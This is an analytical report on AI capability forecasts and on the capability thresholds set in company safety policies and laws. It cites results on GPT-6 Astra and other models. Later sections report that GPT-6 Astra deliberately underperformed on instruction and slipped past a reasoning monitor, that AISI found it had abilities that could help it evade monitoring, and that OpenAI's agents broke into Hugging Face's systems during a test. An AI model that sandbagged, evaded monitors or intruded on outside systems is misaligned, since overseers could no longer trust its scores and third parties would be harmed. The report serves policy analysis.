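AISI has estimated doubling times of 4.7 and 8 months for hacking tasks. At those rates, models would reach ten-year tasks between 2030 and 2033. Mathematicians have spent far more than ten years of work on the Riemann hypothesis. The calculation is crude, since METR's tasks mostly involve software. It also assumes a model has to succeed half the time, but a mathematician with a proof checker needs only one success.

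Forecasts based on time horizons would have predicted changes in employment too early. Most office jobs consist of tasks that take less than a day, so a horizon of 12 hours might suggest that many of these jobs are already at risk. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, a large gap, but did not find that AI was displacing workers generally. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

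Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of these occupations fewer than half do. Scores for how much of a job AI could do explain only part of the variation in who uses it. People doing very similar work differ a lot in their use of AI, so the models' abilities can't be the only limit on adoption.

### Fast change or a normal technology

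In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

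They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to test a system, decide who is responsible for its errors and satisfy regulators, however good the model is. They also object to comparing AI with unaided people, because people will have AI too. And they doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as predicting political events, where the main difficulty is the unpredictability of the world rather than the slowness of human brains.

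People who expect fast change can point out that forecasters keep underestimating the models. In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted the length of the tasks AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030. If it doubled every 4.7 to 8 months, it would reach eight hours between November 2026 and April 2027.

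Researchers put each person's expectations from Anthropic's surveys into an economic model. The median American adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. The largest part of this difference came from beliefs about how much time AI saves. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the employees but only 26% of other adults said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less.

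Anthropic's staff may be right about their own work, but many of them are programmers, who use AI for what it does best and can quickly see whether the code runs. Applying their experience to nurses, builders and shop assistants repeats the mistake of choosing an unrepresentative human baseline. For the economy as a whole, the evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for AI research, because that doesn't require millions of people to change how they work. A few companies already have the researchers and computers, and want to use the newest models immediately. If AI could do the work of a whole research team, progress could speed up even while hospitals were slow to adopt existing products. They can reply that good research also needs slow experiments and judgment. The agents tested by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did lack judgment,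 but that is a limit on what the models can do, and the mathematical forecasts give reason not to assume that such limits will last for decades.

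## How laws and company policies set thresholds by comparison with people

Most countries limit how much alcohol drivers may have in their blood. Legislators want to prevent dangerous driving, but police can't test for that in two minutes at the roadside, so they test for alcohol. Some people drive dangerously below the limit, and a few drive safely above it. Countries accept these mistakes because the test is cheap and alcohol usually makes people drive worse.

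A capability threshold for AI combines a description of an ability, a test for it, and the safeguards a developer must apply if a model has it. Companies usually describe the ability by comparing the model with people, such as being able to help a novice make a known weapon or to replace a team of researchers. But they often test something easier to measure, such as whether the model can answer questions about laboratory work. The threshold works only if the test result usually shows whether a model has the ability, which is doubtful when the test measures knowledge.

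### What the companies' policies say

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025.

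OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two risk levels for models. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open up new routes. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

The table puts the main thresholds of the three companies into plain words.

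| Threshold | What the model must do | Human comparison | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Novice | Uplift |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Help an expert develop a very dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering itself | Expert | Uplift or autonomous work |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Break into many well-protected systems through unknown flaws, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack, without human guidance | None stated | Autonomous work |
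| OpenAI, AI research, High | Help every researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would | Research engineer | Uplift |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with, say, a science degree to make and use one | Person with basic technical training | Uplift |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Fill the place of a rare specialist in a well-funded team | One of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Uplift |
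| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Whole research staff, or past progress | Autonomous work, or its effects |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Help people with modest resources enough to add severe harm | People with low to medium resources | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help enough with major attacks to add severe harm | Attackers in general | Uplift |
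| Google DeepMind, AI research, acceleration | Have made AI progress substantially faster | Past progress | Effects of its work |
| Google DeepMind, AI research, automation | Do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at similar cost | Research team | Autonomous work |

Anthropic's list has no cyber threshold. None of the thresholds in the table is about knowledge, so a company that relies on a knowledge test is using it as evidence of something other than knowledge.

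People without the model also get better at these tasks as other AI spreads, so a policy needs a baseline for measuring the model's help. Google DeepMind's baseline is having no generative AI at all. For new weapons, Anthropic's is having only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each model with the previous one and never find a worrying difference. If ten models in a row each made a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, the total increase would be more than sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). However, Google DeepMind also considers what other companies' public models can do when deciding whether to release its own, and counts the added risk as low if equally capable models are available with few safeguards.

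Anthropic's description of a novice includes people with undergraduate science degrees, who may gain more from a model than the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial did.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if a single year brings that much. Making each researcher twice as productive might not double the pace, because twice the effort doesn't always bring twice the progress.

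### Written tests for a practical threshold

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, which means it might help novices create known biological threats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the four tests behind this rating. All four consist of written questions about laboratory work, mostly about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. OpenAI compares the model's score with experts' scores.

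The model refuses some of the questions because OpenAI has trained it not to help with dangerous biology. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as a right answer.

| Test | Questions | Expert score used as the bar | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, with some images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
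| Hands-on and little-known facts | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The bar for the 60-question test is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. For the other tests, it is roughly the score needed to beat 80% of the experts.

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passed. The model passed the 60-question test only because of the 16 questions it refused or didn't fully answer. If it had got more than six of these wrong, it would have failed that test, and only two of the four would count as passed.

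The threshold concerns novices in a laboratory, but the written tests compare the model with experts. OpenAI connects the two by assuming that novices fail mainly because they lack practical laboratory knowledge and can't find out what went wrong, so a model that is better than most experts at this could help them succeed. This assumption is reasonable, but the novices in Active Site's trial gained no clear benefit. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary and says that laboratory studies may change it.

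For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI uses tests closer to research. The model has to predict the results of real experiments, such as how a change to a protein affects its function, and most of these experiments are unpublished. GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four current tests. The pass marks are based largely on judgment. To set them for three of the tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and held internal discussions, and it says it was difficult to choose suitable marks.

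For AI research, OpenAI tests models on pieces of autonomous work. In one test, the model has to find 41 real faults in OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, still below OpenAI's threshold for High.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for hacking

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in any area. The company announced on August 7, 2026, before testing was complete, that it could not rule out this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused all internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly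 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities. By then the company had collected several kinds of evidence.

The first was a benchmark on which the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs programs. It scored 100%, but the benchmark gives full credit if any one of five attempts succeeds. Some of the score may also have come from memory. In one task, the model could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different one from 2024. To test the model without remembered answers, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training text ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

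The most convincing evidence came from attacks on real software, which showed an ability that written questions about hacking could not have shown. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas. In 29 hours the model broke into a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

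Outside testing gave a more mixed result. In Irregular's tests, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and none of its attacks on fully protected targets succeeded.

OpenAI's definition requires a model to break into "many" hardened systems or to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards, although it could have argued that the model fell short because a browser and an operating system are only two systems. AISI's later test on a simulated company network supports OpenAI's decision.

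The definition doesn't compare the model with people. A useful comparison would have been hard to choose, because the danger depends on whether the model can defeat the defences, and it makes little difference whether it is better than the median hacker or the best one. Regulators could also describe other dangers by what a system would have to overcome.

### Expert-level help and computing power

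California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop such models must publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for not following it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write to comply with such laws. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the law's computing thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

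The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by providing "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. That phrase could mean, among other things, that the model gives the kind of help an expert would give, or that it enables its users to do what an expert can do.

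On the first reading, a written test is good evidence, and OpenAI's o3, which outscored most virologists on one, probably met the threshold in early 2025. On the second, we would need evidence that people do better with a model's help, which Active Site's trial did not provide. Depending on the reading, the threshold could therefore cover a model from early 2025 or none of the models yet tested on novices in a laboratory.

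SB 53 also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from public sources other than AI. This exclusion treats a model like a library if it only repeats textbooks, and is similar to the internet-only baseline used in uplift studies. But a novice may need many public facts, chosen and explained in the right order, which a search engine doesn't do. If courts considered each fact separately, they could miss most of the help the model gave.

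The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets a threshold based on training computation, not comparison with people. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission can also designate models below the limit, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be exempt. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also refers to the most advanced models rather than to people.

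We can estimate training calculations as six for each parameter and each token of training text, provided the model uses all its parameters on every token. For the two models used as examples earlier, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

8 billion parameters: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

1 trillion parameters: 6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵

The smaller model is well below both limits. The larger one is above the European limit and just below the Californian one.

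A developer can calculate the computing power needed for training before it starts, and nobody has to decide who counts as a novice. But this figure is a weak measure of what the model can do. Li found that models of a given size have become much more skilled while recalling hardly any more rare facts. A fixed limit on computing power is therefore a better rough guide to knowledge than to competence, and the models that fall under it become more skilled each year.

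The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act partly makes up for this. Developers who follow it assess, among other risks, whether a model could make it easier for malicious people to obtain weapons, which requires comparing what those people could do with the model and without it.

### Proposals in Congress and a definition of superintelligence

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, which would require a way to identify them.

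Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would favour quick tests, because an eight-week laboratory trial before every release would be slow and expensive. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how much of the research the models do. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require comparing models with earlier models rather than with people. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time.

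Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act defines superintelligence, but a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 does. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply the term to an AI system that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
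- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

Today's best agents meet part of the first condition. They can work for days without help, but it is debatable whether they work "effectively". When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days to do research, the agents abandoned good ideas too early.

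The second condition doesn't define the human comparison group. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 probably meet it on most cognitive tasks done in writing if the comparison is with the median adult, but probably don't if it is with paid professionals, since Claude Fable 5 fell short of professionals on most freelance projects.

The words "potentially" and "plausibly" make the third condition easy to meet. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra below High for improving AI. But AISI, which also tested the model for OpenAI, found that it had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, though AISI did not test whether it could actually do so.

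A lawyer could therefore reasonably argue that superintelligence already exists under this bill, by comparing the models with the median adult and reading the other conditions generously. The same models fall far short of the definition used by Genewein and colleagues, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. A legislator who voted for controls on "superintelligence" with that stricter definition in mind might be surprised that they applied to a chatbot already on sale.

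### Triggering too early

If a model can meet a threshold by answering questions, the threshold may require safeguards even when the model gives novices little real help. OpenAI's biology rating may be an example.

The argument for using knowledge tests anyway is that they are cheap and fast. A company can run hundreds of questions on every new model in a day, while a laboratory trial takes so long that the models it tested may be out of date by the time the results appear. A low score is also informative, even if a high one is not, because a model that knows nothing about virology can't give good advice about it.

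Imagine that one new model in five would give novices dangerous help. A knowledge test flags 95% of the dangerous models, but also 60% of the harmless ones. If a model passes the bar, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 20% to 28%:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

If it falls short, the chance drops to 3%:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.03

The company can then save its expensive trials for the models that pass. In the meantime, precautions may be justified even if the danger is unlikely, because an epidemic would be far worse than some unnecessary refusals. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra refused about 2% of harmless biology requests.

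One objection is that a test stops being useful once every new model passes it. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for this reason. Scores can also stay flat while models become more useful. On one set of questions about human pathogens, the nonprofit SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 66.5%. But when agents had to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without safety training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

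A low score is also reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it hides its knowledge by choice, but the result weakens the case for relying on low scores.

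### Triggering too late

A threshold that requires a model to do everything by itself may trigger safeguards too late. Suppose AI does 95% of the work in a research project almost instantly, and people do the other 5% at their usual speed. The project then goes about 20 times as fast, but the threshold triggers no safeguards because the model hasn't replaced the whole team. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoid this with a second threshold for faster progress.

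Google DeepMind's second threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so nobody can confirm that a model meets it until the speed-up has happened. The company therefore also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it before a model reaches the full level.

The wording of Anthropic's thresholds lets it act on what it expects as well as what it observes. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold because of the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast gives more time to prepare, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast. Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. The contents of Anthropic's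 August *Risk Report* (2026) list updates to its thresholds for AI research and new weapons.

SB 53 may also apply too late to hacking. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal reads and approves each step of an attack that a model planned, he is arguably overseeing it, so that part of the definition would not apply, even though the damage would be the same.

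The attack on Hugging Face is an example of a threshold set too high. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. GPT-6 Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so the framework did not require safeguards during the test. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for released models would have prevented the attack.

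A company can reduce both errors by requiring stronger evidence for safeguards that would do more harm if the alarm were false. A high score on a written test could be enough to require monitoring and a proper trial, which do little harm. The company would need stronger evidence, such as successful attacks on real software, before it withheld a model from the public. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it tightened security on a suspicion and then spent several weeks gathering evidence.

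### Regulating knowledge and access

Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, would move the focus away from how intelligent a system is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes an agent's competence as a sum:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

I is intelligence, K is knowledge useful for the task, and C is control, meaning everything the agent is able and permitted to do. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term represents working out something new, the second represents following a known procedure, and the third represents the effect of power alone. For example, a clerk who can shut down a power station by pressing a button can do damage without intelligence or knowledge.

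Every term contains control (C), so halving an agent's control halves its competence. If control, intelligence and knowledge all start at 1, removing the intelligence lowers the sum from 3 to 2, and removing the knowledge lowers it to 1. An encyclopedia has a lot of knowledge (K) but almost no control, so it can do very little. This formula contradicts B2, since more knowledge adds nothing when an agent has no way to act on it.

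Luuk defines intelligence as skill in choosing which ideas to test, given the same knowledge. Suppose an agent picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, and a share r of the ideas would work. Its chance of picking one that works is:

β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten works, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds on 91% of its picks and one with β = 0.1 succeeds on 19%, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. That ratio never exceeds nine (0.9 / 0.1), however rare good ideas become. In Luuk's simulations, when tests were quick and purely digital, requiring permission for certain steps reduced this kind of advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. He concludes that governments should mainly limit what agents can do and what they can find out.

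Luuk's formula is an illustration rather than a result, and control matters most in it because he built it that way. The limit of nine also depends on his assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of ideas, but a clever scientist can also devise a faster test or one experiment that settles a hundred questions. The limit would be 100 if the comparison were with a less capable agent, at β = 0.009.

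Limits on knowledge are most plausible for biology, where tests are slow and a developer could leave certain laboratory methods out of the training text. But an agent with web access could look up many of those methods, and vaccine researchers need them too. Such limits would do less against hacking. GPT-6 Astra found flaws that nobody had published, so removing documents from its training text would not have hidden them. Luuk accepts that his argument is weaker for purely digital work.

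Limits on an AI system's access don't depend on any comparison with people. An airline that caps its AI agent's refunds at $200 knows the most it can lose on each one, whether or not the agent is cleverer than its staff. A cap like this doesn't help when the model only gives advice, because it doesn't restrict the person who acts on that advice.
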